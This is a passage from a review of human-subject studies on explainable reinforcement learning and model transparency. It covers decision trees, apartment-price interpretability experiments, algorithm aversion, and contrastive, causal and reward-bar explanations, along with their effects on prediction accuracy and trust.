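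One participant said the program made them "second guess" their first choice when it was supposed to reassure them, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task. A participant who saw the tree said it helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the agent's decisions. One person who received text ignored the explanation and preferred to rely on the video.

### Preferring the less helpful version

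Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although people who used the text made worse predictions. They rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program.

Users rated the simplified text higher but predicted the car's behavior less well with it, so a designer who chose a format by surveying users would have picked the less helpful one. In the pension experiment, by contrast, people were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations.

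The preference for text might change with practice, since participants spent only about 18 minutes on the whole study. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest following people over several days. They also recommend matching the format to the person, which makes sense if beginners gain less from trees. But if people could choose the format themselves, many would probably choose text.

### Trust in the driving study

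None of the four formats significantly affected trust. Participants who saw the tree understood the car better than those who saw text, but the study found no sign that they trusted it more. This counts against the idea that people automatically trust a policy more when they understand it better. The study did not test whether people trust a readable policy more than a black box, because every participant saw a readable one.

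The survey questions also make the result hard to interpret. Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted a survey about online services by replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent", so participants responded to statements such as "I trust this explainable agent". A participant who believed the tree but thought the car drove badly would not have known how to answer. Tambwekar and Gombolay decided against a widely used trust scale for explainable AI because it assumes considerable experience with the system. They also suggest that participants may not have felt the consequences of relying on a self-driving car because they were only watching a simulation.

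The opening video may have mattered more than the format. People who saw the car reach the finish line had a more positive attitude toward the agent than people who saw it crash. One analysis found that the video was also strongly related to trust, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions, so Tambwekar and Gombolay say only that success appears to be important. The video did not affect how well people predicted what the car would do.

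The same policy drove the car in both videos, so people who fully understood it should have trusted it equally whichever video they saw, even though it is normally reasonable to trust a car less after a crash. If the video did affect trust, people were judging the car partly by one minute of driving even though they had the complete policy in front of them.

### Tracing trees for *Ms. Pac-Man*

Two later studies asked people to trace policies for an Atari game. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. *ReShap*, by a team that includes both of them, used almost the same design with 50 people. Participants saw states from *Ms. Pac-Man* along with a decision tree fitted to a neural network, and worked out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their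 answers and how long they took. After four such questions, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they would fully rely on its decisions.

Unlike Silva and colleagues, these researchers set out to measure accuracy. But they used one tree for one game, so we can't tell from their results whether a tree is easier to predict than a formula, or a small tree easier than a large one. The trust ratings that follow the four questions cover only the tree, unlike the ratings of game clips, so we don't know whether people would have rated the original network the same.

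Even so, Qian and Zhao write that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent's behavior, and *ReShap* concludes that its method preserves comprehensibility and trust. Supporting either claim requires a comparison with a second group of people or a second policy.

*ReShap*'s questions also don't seem to match its tree. According to the paper, the researchers based the four questions on the printed tree for *Ms. Pac-Man*, and each question gives readings for features 2, 4 and 12. But the tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the worked example goes on to test features 7 and 11. A person who had only the three listed readings couldn't get past the first test. The readings are also on a different scale. The worked example uses 6.81, 0 and 11.71, while the first question gives 15,111.683 for feature 12.

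The questions do fit the tree that Qian and Zhao used. Their worked example tests exactly these features, with thresholds in the thousands, and the second question in *ReShap* can be answered from it:

1. Feature 12 is 6,892.5. This is below 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 765.0. This is below 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is 6,187.5. This is below 6,694.6, so go left and choose action 7.

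The researchers most likely replaced the tree when they changed their method but kept the old questions. If so, the 50 participants' answers and trust ratings apply to the earlier tree. Until the researchers explain the mismatch, those results can't support any claim about the tree printed in *ReShap*.

### Correct answers without understanding

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow the three steps above to action 7 without knowing whether a ghost is nearby or why the agent should move in that direction.

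*ReShap* used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn a path through the tree into a readable explanation, with instructions to translate the numbers into a reason that made sense in the game. The model's explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is accurate, but it only repeats the path. The model had no other information about the features, so it could not have given a better reason without making one up.

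The researchers acknowledge the problem and hope to use models that process both images and text to give the features meanings. That could help, but a name that is only roughly right could mislead readers, as the label "somebody is due home" does when the calendar is out of date.

Both studies mark an answer as correct if it matches the tree, but the tree may also differ from the original network. In Qian and Zhao's tests on another game, *Road Runner*, one of their trees chose the same action as the network in only 54.7 percent of states, so someone who traced that tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network almost half the time.

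### When a small tree helps

The best evidence for the first step comes from the driving study, where people had a tree of seven tests about things they could see on the road. It is reasonable to expect similar results for other policies of this kind. The study's age matters little, because using a newer algorithm to produce a tree of seven tests doesn't make it harder to read. But many trees that engineers call readable are much larger, or test things that nobody can see.

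None of these experiments varied the size of the tree, but size would probably matter even to a reader who follows only one path, because each test on the path is another chance to make a mistake. A reader who makes a mistake on 2 percent of tests would get through three tests without one 94 percent of the time, ten tests 82 percent of the time, and twenty tests 67 percent of the time. The share of correct answers would be somewhat higher, because a wrong turn sometimes leads to the right action. A program that highlights the path would remove most of these errors, but the person would then be reading the program's prediction instead of making their own.

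Questions about the whole policy, such as when a lander fires its main engine, become difficult much sooner, because the reader has to find every ending with that action and combine the tests that lead to each one. An inspector needs to answer such questions, but none of these studies tested whether people can.

Even the smallest tree may not help people predict a policy if its features are meaningless to them. In the driving study, participants could tell from the traffic which branch applied, but a viewer can't tell from a picture of *Ms. Pac-Man* whether feature 12 is above 14,173. Without a display of the feature values, the viewer can't use the tree to predict the game, and even with one, the tree doesn't tell them what to watch for.

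The lunar lander tree in *ReShap* would have made a better test. On one of its paths, the lander fires its main engine if its vertical speed is at most −0.05, its angular velocity is at most 0.02, and its vertical speed is at most −0.1. A reader can see that the third condition makes the first unnecessary on this path, and can restate the rule as "if the lander is falling fast and isn't turning too quickly in one direction, it slows its descent." They could then watch a landing and predict when the engine will fire, without looking at the numbers.

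## Whether people follow a simple, visible model more closely

The driving study had no group with a hidden policy, so it could not show whether people rely more on a model when they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data. They expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely than a complex, hidden one, but found no significant difference.

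### One prediction, four displays

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight features of each apartment, such as number of bedrooms, square footage and distance from the subway, along with a model's prediction. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number (its coefficient) and adds up the results.

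The researchers varied two things about the model. It used either two of the eight features or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. That made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

so an apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet comes to $890,000.

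The two-feature and eight-feature models had the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage. The researchers also picked ordinary apartments for which both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, and showed participants only the rounded price. Everyone therefore got the same advice about these apartments, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the model was displayed. Comparisons between a readable policy and a neural network can rarely isolate this effect, because the two usually differ in quality too.

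The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They practiced on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then they went through twelve new ones without feedback. For each of these, the people with a model:

1. guessed what the model would predict;
2. saw its prediction and rated their confidence that it was right;
3. gave their own estimate of the selling price.

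The guess in step 1 measures how well someone can predict the model. The gap between the model's prediction and the person's estimate in step 3 measures how closely they follow the model.

### Predicting the model and following it

People who saw the visible two-feature model were much better at predicting it than the other groups (p < 0.001). The group that saw all eight coefficients did worst, with an average error $129,000 higher than the two-feature group's. It did worse even than people who saw no coefficients. People with a hidden model could still rely on its past predictions, while those with eight coefficients may have tried the arithmetic and become confused, though the researchers did not record how anyone reached their guess.

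On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-feature model did (p = 0.5). The researchers had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, or about 4 percent of the average selling price, so they could have missed a small effect. People with a model were more accurate on these apartments than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself, so following it more closely would have reduced their errors. Average errors in the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000.

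People reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow that model more closely. The difference in confidence may not be real. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results for predicting and following the model were the same, but the difference in confidence was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.30).

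### The apartment with three bathrooms

The formula has an obvious weakness, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom no matter how many people could live in the apartment. The researchers invented an apartment to exploit this, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it at

$$3 \times \$350{,}000 + 726 \times \$1{,}000 - \$260{,}000 = \$1{,}516{,}000$$

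which participants saw as $1.5 million. With a single bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000.

People with visible models gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people with hidden models did (p = 0.003). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to be better at correcting the mistake, because anyone who can see the coefficients can see where the extra $700,000 comes from. People who saw the visible two-feature model hardly corrected the price, with an average estimate of $1.48 million. The same thing happened in the second experiment (p < 0.001), where their average estimate was $146,000 and the model's price was $150,000.

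The invented apartment never sold, so the exact error in these estimates is unknown. The researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. In both experiments, people without a model were the most accurate on this apartment, and people with visible models were less accurate than people with hidden ones. Yet the visible and hidden groups did not differ significantly in how far they strayed from the model's prediction. This is probably because the measure ignores direction, so an estimate $100,000 above the prediction counts the same as one $100,000 below it. Some people may have raised the price instead of lowering it.

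### Weight of advice

The gap between a person's estimate and the model's prediction is a crude measure of influence. Suppose the model predicts $1 million and two people both settle on $900,000. If one of them would have said $880,000 anyway and the other would have said $500,000, the model has influenced the second person far more. Psychologists who study advice deal with this by asking for an estimate before the advice as well as after it, and calculating the weight of advice:

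$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first guess, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final guess. If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000, they have moved $100,000 of a possible $200,000, so the weight is 0.5. It is 0 for someone who keeps their first guess and 1 for someone who adopts the prediction. For the two people who settled on $900,000, the weights are about 0.17 and 0.8.

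The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out. The formula ignores direction, so a person who responds to the advice by moving away from it, from $800,000 to $700,000, also scores 0.5.

The third experiment used this measure. In a trial run, people saw the model after each first guess, and those with the visible two-feature model began making first guesses closer to its predictions, which they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the coefficients and were using them to price new apartments. That may be a benefit of a simple, visible model, but it would have spoiled the comparison. In the full experiment, 1,000 new people therefore priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then went through them again with the model's predictions and revised their guesses.

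People gave the visible two-feature model about as much weight as the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.21). Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them no more weight than people who knew they came from a model (p = 0.70). This time, showing people the coefficients did no detectable harm on the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.85).

### Separating visibility from simplicity

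A visible two-feature model differs from a hidden eight-feature model in both visibility and number of features. If being visible makes people follow a model less and having fewer features makes them follow it more, the two effects can cancel out. The paper's appendix also analyzes each factor separately. It does not give the direction of the effects, but readers can work out the direction from the comparisons between groups.

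| Measure, on ordinary apartments | Visible two-feature model compared with hidden eight-feature model | Both visible models compared with both hidden models |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model, first experiment | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | Lower (p = 0.016) |
| Closeness to the model, second experiment | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |
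| Closeness to the model, third experiment | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | Higher (p = 0.04) |
| Weight of advice, third experiment | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | Higher (p = 0.001) |

People followed visible models slightly less closely than hidden ones in the first experiment, but gave visible models more weight in the third. Both effects are small, at roughly 0.15 and 0.23 standard deviations, and the researchers had not preregistered these comparisons. Still, the weight-of-advice result from the third experiment is the paper's best support for the idea that people rely more on a model when they can see how it works. Perhaps seeing the coefficients gave people a reason to revise a guess they had already made. In the first two experiments, they had no earlier guess to revise.

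### Pointing out the unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why visible coefficients did harm in two experiments and none in the third. One is information overload, by which they mean that a display full of numbers draws visual attention away from the apartment, so people fail to notice its strange layout. They don't mean the effort of holding numbers in memory. In the third experiment, people had already looked at every apartment before any coefficients appeared.

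The other is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number already in view. In the first two experiments, each person's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People with the visible two-feature model had guessed accurately, so the figure on their screen was close to $1.5 million. People with a hidden model had guessed lower, because they wrongly assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout.

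The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed this anchor by not asking anyone to guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature model, either visible or hidden, and two invented apartments. One was the 726-square-foot apartment from before. The other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model predicted a price of $1.14 million for it. Half of the participants saw a red message above these apartments about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

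Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for both apartments), so the harm did not depend on having guessed the model's prediction first. The message led people to correct the model more and removed most of the difference between the two groups. For the larger apartment, the groups were practically identical (p = 0.996). For the smaller one, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.10), though some of it may have remained.

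### Was it information overload?

These results fit the overload account, as do those for the visible eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, the people who saw that model were the worst at predicting its output, deviated most from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in their own estimates. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

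Clutter explains the results for the three-bathroom apartment less well. If clutter hid the odd layout, eight coefficients should have hidden it better than two, but in both of the first two experiments, people who saw only two coefficients gave the estimates closest to the inflated price. Anchoring may explain this, because those people had also guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The fourth experiment removed the anchor but tested only two coefficients, so we don't know whether a longer formula does more harm than a short one.

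Alternatively, people may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price anyway. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 has a reason for the high figure and may find it convincing, while someone with a hidden model sees only a surprising number. The red message would help in this case too, because it told people to consider the layout as well as pointing it out. Asking people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would separate the two explanations, because many wouldn't know if they had been overloaded. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what participants were thinking or attending to.

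### When a visible rule looks too simple

The apartment experiments suggest that making a simple model visible changes people's reliance on it very little. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) found a case in which making the model visible clearly reduced reliance. In a preregistered experiment, 509 people forecast the demand for ten products. For each product, they looked at a chart of ten past periods, made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast and revised their own. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

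All participants received the same advice. One group heard only that it came from an algorithm. Another learned that the algorithm took the average of the last ten periods. A third learned that the algorithm was a neural network, and got an explanation of how such networks work and the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast.

| What participants learned about the algorithm | How well they felt they understood it (1 to 7) | Weight of advice | Average error of final forecast |
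|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 units |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 units |

The people who said they understood the algorithm best used it least, and their errors were 21.4 percent larger than those of people who knew nothing about it. The algorithm's advice had an average error of 66 units, so every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all of the advice. Explaining the neural network slightly increased the weight people gave its advice (p = 0.019) but made no significant difference to their accuracy.

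Participants who knew how the algorithm worked also rated whether it was too simple or too complex for the task. Those who considered it too simple gave its forecasts about 15 percentage points less weight for each further point on the scale. Considering it too complex made no significant difference. This fits Lim and Oppenheimer's proposal that people want an explanation to be as complex as the thing it explains, since a jagged chart of demand looks too complex for an average to predict. It seems to conflict, however, with Lombrozo's finding that people prefer simple explanations.

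In this task, the researchers generated demand that fluctuated at random around a fixed level, so the average was the best available forecast and any trend a participant saw in the chart was noise. Outside the laboratory, people may be right to suspect that a rule is too simple. For example, a householder might object that a heating system with only two tests doesn't account for frost.

People may also ask for transparency but use advice less once they know how it is produced. Haubitz and colleagues surveyed 450 students, and 94.9 percent said they would want to know how an algorithm advising them worked. In an experiment with the same class, students chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. The algorithm repeatedly picked the part with the highest ratio of value to weight, which gave the best possible answer in every round. Students who learned this followed its advice less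 often than students who didn't.

The same team (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues) found a similar result in an earlier forecasting experiment, reported in *Keep It Mystic?*. Explaining a simple but optimal algorithm helped people understand it better, but also led them to value its advice less, use it less and perform worse.

### Studies from 2025

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people choose to use a model at all. In their preregistered experiment, 280 people predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, for a bonus of up to £5. The model added up separate contributions from six features, such as the temperature and the time of day. One group saw a graph of each feature's contribution, and the other was not shown how the model worked. Both groups learned that its predictions were off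 by 80 bikes on average.

Before they started, 180 of the participants had to decide whether to use the model for all 20 of their predictions. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9 percent chose it, compared with 60.2 percent of those who hadn't (p = 0.72). With groups of this size, the true effect of the graphs could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Those who had seen the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, 109 bikes compared with 116, but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect that small reliably.

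Control over the model's output made a bigger difference. When people could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged (p = 0.003). This replicated a 2018 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues. A designer who mainly wants people to use a policy might therefore do better to let them adjust its actions than to show them how it works.

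Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, got a more favorable result. Participants divided their reliance between a sales forecast from a product manager and one from a data scientist who used an algorithm. In an experiment with three levels of detail about the algorithm, people relied on it more as they learned more, but only up to a point. The other experiment gave weak support. Telling people how the algorithm worked had no clear effect by itself. People who were both told this and prompted to think analytically gave the algorithm a weight of 61 percent, compared with 54 percent for people who had neither (p = 0.049), but this difference appeared only in a restricted sample of 132 people.

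A lack of financial incentive does not seem to explain the weak results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, so their participants lost no money by ignoring good advice. But Haubitz and colleagues and Bohlen and colleagues paid for accuracy, and neither team found that people used a simple, visible model significantly more.

Whether transparency appears to raise trust may depend on the type of study. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) maps findings from published research, including claims about how transparency affects trust. Trust rose with transparency in 94 of the 103 claims based on observation without experimental controls, and in eight of the 14 based on controlled experiments. The other six experimental claims were of no effect. Several claims can come from the same paper, and the counts don't measure the size of any effect. They may still help explain why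 the belief that transparency builds trust is so common.

### From apartment prices to policies

None of these experiments involved a policy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for experts, other tasks or other kinds of model, such as decision trees. An engineer with years of turbine experience, for instance, may spot a strange reading even when many other numbers surround it.

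People who use a policy can also learn from repeated experience. The apartment participants received no feedback after the practice round, and their estimate for one apartment had no effect on the next task. A householder who overrides the system and turns the heating down at four o'clock finds out by five whether that was wise, and the room is colder when the next decision is made. After a winter of such decisions, the system's record may matter more to the householder than whether they can read its decision tree.

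Researchers would also need a different measure of influence, because people can move part of the way towards a predicted price but can only accept or reject an action such as "heating on". The nearest equivalent to weight of advice is how often people who have first made their own choice switch when the policy disagrees. If a householder disagrees with the tree on 20 occasions and switches on 5 of them, the rate is 25 percent. Researchers could repeat the apartment experiment with a policy by comparing this rate for a visible tree and a hidden one that takes the same actions.

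Seeing a model's coefficients made people miss its mistakes, and whether seeing a tree would do the same depends on why. If the problem was clutter, a small tree should cause less of it, because each case follows one short path, whereas a linear formula applies every coefficient to every apartment. But if people were persuaded by a rule they could follow, a tree might be just as bad. For example, a householder checking the heating from a hotel during a hard frost might see that the tree's output is "off" because nobody is home. That reasoning is easy to follow, so the householder might not notice that it ignores the risk of frozen pipes.

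A warning about the frost would help here, as the red message did with the bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. Such a warning would work equally well with a black box, so its success would not support the case for readable policies.

The researchers themselves did benefit from a readable model. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a fault before anybody used the model. Participants saw the same coefficients while pricing one apartment after another, and mostly did not correct the mistake.

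## Whether a selected explanation works better than the whole policy

Seeing less of the model might have helped the people who priced apartments. If people want explanations of automated agents to be selected and contrastive, as they do for everyday events, a short answer that addresses the foil (the alternative they expected) should help them more than a full description of the policy.

### A maze and a player called Alice

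Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared the two directly. Participants saw an agent in a maze of 20 by 20 squares and predicted its next move with the help of a decision tree. In the complete version, every path through the tree ended in a move. In the contrastive version, some paths ended in "same as Alice" instead. Alice was another player, whose rule participants had to memorize first: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if something is in the way. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy, the contrastive tree gives

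$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_{\text{Alice}}(s) \\ \text{same as Alice} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

We could also explain the heating policy by contrast with what it replaced. Suppose the old thermostat turned the heating on whenever the room was below 19 degrees. The full description of the new policy needs two tests, but the contrastive explanation needs only one. The heating is off if nobody is home or due, and otherwise it works as it did with the old thermostat. This explanation is useful to anyone who remembers what the old thermostat did.

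The researchers generated policies at random, fitted both kinds of tree to each, and kept only trees that matched the policy in at least 99 percent of test states. They chose policies for which each tree was either small (three tests deep, with four or five end points) or large (five deep, with nine or ten). Each participant answered four questions with each kind of tree, one for each combination of sizes.

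| Size of the trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No significant difference |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

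None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and the contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, even when it had about half as many end points. It was ahead on accuracy only in the last row, by about four people out of 50. A contrastive explanation should help most in that case, so the lead may be a real effect that the study was too small to detect.

The participants were also unusually good at reading trees, because the researchers had dropped 36 of the original 87 who couldn't answer the practice questions in two tries. Those 36 might have gained more from a shorter tree.

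Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering Alice's rule took extra effort. In half of the contrastive questions, the path ended in "same as Alice", so participants had to apply a second rule after finishing the tree. If this caused the delay, participants should not have been slower on the other half.

It is also doubtful that Alice was a foil, since nobody had expected the agent to move like her and participants had learned her rule only minutes earlier. They were predicting where the agent would go, not asking why it had gone left instead of up. For prediction, a complete tree is hard to improve on as long as it fits on the screen.

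### Causal answers to people's own questions

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, let people choose what to ask. Their agent played a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army and try to destroy their opponent's. The researchers drew by hand a graph of what affects what in the game. For example, supply depots and barracks let the player train more soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. During training, a program learned how strongly each action changed each quantity.

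Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program works out the answer in three steps:

1. It follows the graph from building a depot to the goal of destroying the enemy.
2. It does the same for barracks, using the values at which building barracks would have been the best choice.
3. It compares the two and keeps what differs. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot, and barracks would have been the better choice if it had three.

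The printed answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It leaves out both numbers and doesn't mention barracks. Participants also saw the relevant part of the graph, but the sentence omitted much of the contrast the program found.

The experiment had 120 participants in four groups, none of which saw the whole policy. One group watched clips of the game without explanations. Another also read which quantities each action was likely to increase. The other two could ask for causal explanations, one group in a standard version and the other in a more detailed one. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. People with the standard causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight right, compared with 4.2 for those who had only watched and 4.5 for those who had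 read about single quantities. Both differences were significant. People with the detailed version did slightly worse than those with the standard one, but not significantly, so the study doesn't show whether leaving out detail helped.

Madumal and colleagues also tested whether a better understanding of the agent promotes trust, which is the second step of the argument for readable policies. Causal explanations improved people's predictions, and people rated them more satisfying than explanations about single quantities. But the causal explanations did not significantly change how confident people were in the agent, or how predictable, reliable or safe people thought it was. The average trust ratings were somewhat higher, so a small effect is possible. The researchers add that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case people were right not to trust it more.

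The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better. A survey, *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), repeats the claim.

### What the agent will do next

In a later paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the same team pointed out a weakness in these explanations. The graph describes how the game works, so it shows why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. The team therefore fitted a small decision tree to the agent's behavior and took the reasons from the tree, dropping any that had no causal link to the action.

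They also asked 30 people to explain the agent's behavior in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned something the agent would do later, such as building barracks *so that it could then train soldiers*. The team trained a network to predict this later action, which they called the distal action, and added it to the explanation. The new answer to "Why not build barracks?" was that the agent has fewer soldiers than the ideal 18, so it is training one now to make an attack possible.

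Ninety people tried three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. The table shows how many of their answers were correct.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they beat causal explanations significantly only in the third. In that scenario, people also found them more satisfying than causal explanations on every measure. However, participants there answered a different question. They had to say what *they* would do next to help the agent, and someone who knows what the agent is preparing for is already close to the answer. The team did not measure trust this time.

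### Reward bars and saliency maps

Explanations can also show which inputs influence the agent's choice and what reward it predicts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of explanation with a game in which a tank must attack something in one of four parts of a map. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses them when it or its friends are damaged.

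A saliency map highlights the objects that most affect a neural network's output. The researchers made theirs by changing one thing at a time, for instance turning a friendly fort into an enemy one, and measuring how much the output changed. Reward bars split the total reward the agent expects from an action into its sources:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ is a type of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. In the heating example, during the hour before the family returns, "on" would have a bar of −0.2 for gas and "off" would have a bar of −0.9 for the cold hour that follows. Anyone who compares the bars can see why the heating is on rather than off, and what it is for.

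The 124 participants had no training in AI. Each saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted what the tank would attack and then saw its choice with any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). This doesn't prove that people need both, because with about 31 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a benefit from the bars alone. People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

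The scoring may have favored the bars. Participants earned marks for writing that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars. But the bars also showed a less obvious fault: the agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. This was left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random. Only eight people noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

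Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Participants' accuracy varied from one decision to the next, with no sign that they were learning. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. One person with no explanation got one of these right by assuming that the tank would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to take everything into account. Seeing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone, so two partial explanations can evidently be as much of a burden as a complete one.

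### Why, why not and when

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, a program that answers three kinds of question about a policy. It first fits a decision tree that agrees with the policy in at least 99 percent of states. To explain why the agent took an action, it combines the tests on the relevant path through the tree into a range for each reading. To explain why the agent didn't take another action, it finds the most similar state in which the agent would have taken that action and shows the rules for both states side by side. To explain when the agent takes an action, it shows the three paths to that action that cover the most states.

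In the paper's example, a robot can carry two boxes but never picks up more than one. A user sees it pass a second box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The two rules show that the robot picks up boxes only when it is carrying nothing, and the answer to a "when?" question confirms that this is always true. The user now knows the robot's rule but not the reason for it.

PolicyExplainer measures similarity as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, so the state it finds may be very different from what the user had in mind.

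Ten graduate students rated PolicyExplainer higher than a text-based system for understanding and trust, and some gave up on the text. But the text listed every condition under which the agent would act, while PolicyExplainer showed a few of them in a diagram, so we can't tell whether the students preferred the selection or the diagram. The students only rated the explanations and didn't have to predict anything. Three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer on a simulated drug-treatment policy found it easy to use.

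### Anticipating the user's mistake

An explainer who doesn't know what the user expected can guess. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) did this for exercise advice in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The advice came from a simulated AI model that made single recommendations, so the study is more about explaining advice than explaining a policy.

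Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended Pilates for her. A one-sided explanation covered how strenuous Pilates is, how it serves her goals and whether it suits her taste for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation began with resistance training, the choice most people would make, and then covered only the difference, that Pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers had predicted that choice with a model trained on other people's unaided choices.

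The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table gives their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help with the middle 14 questions | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
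| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was less than half a question out of five, and the researchers tested people only immediately afterwards. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that a selected explanation can teach more than a full list of reasons.

It did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its recommendation 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. The study's design may partly explain this. Whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the foil was also wrong, and usually less tempting.

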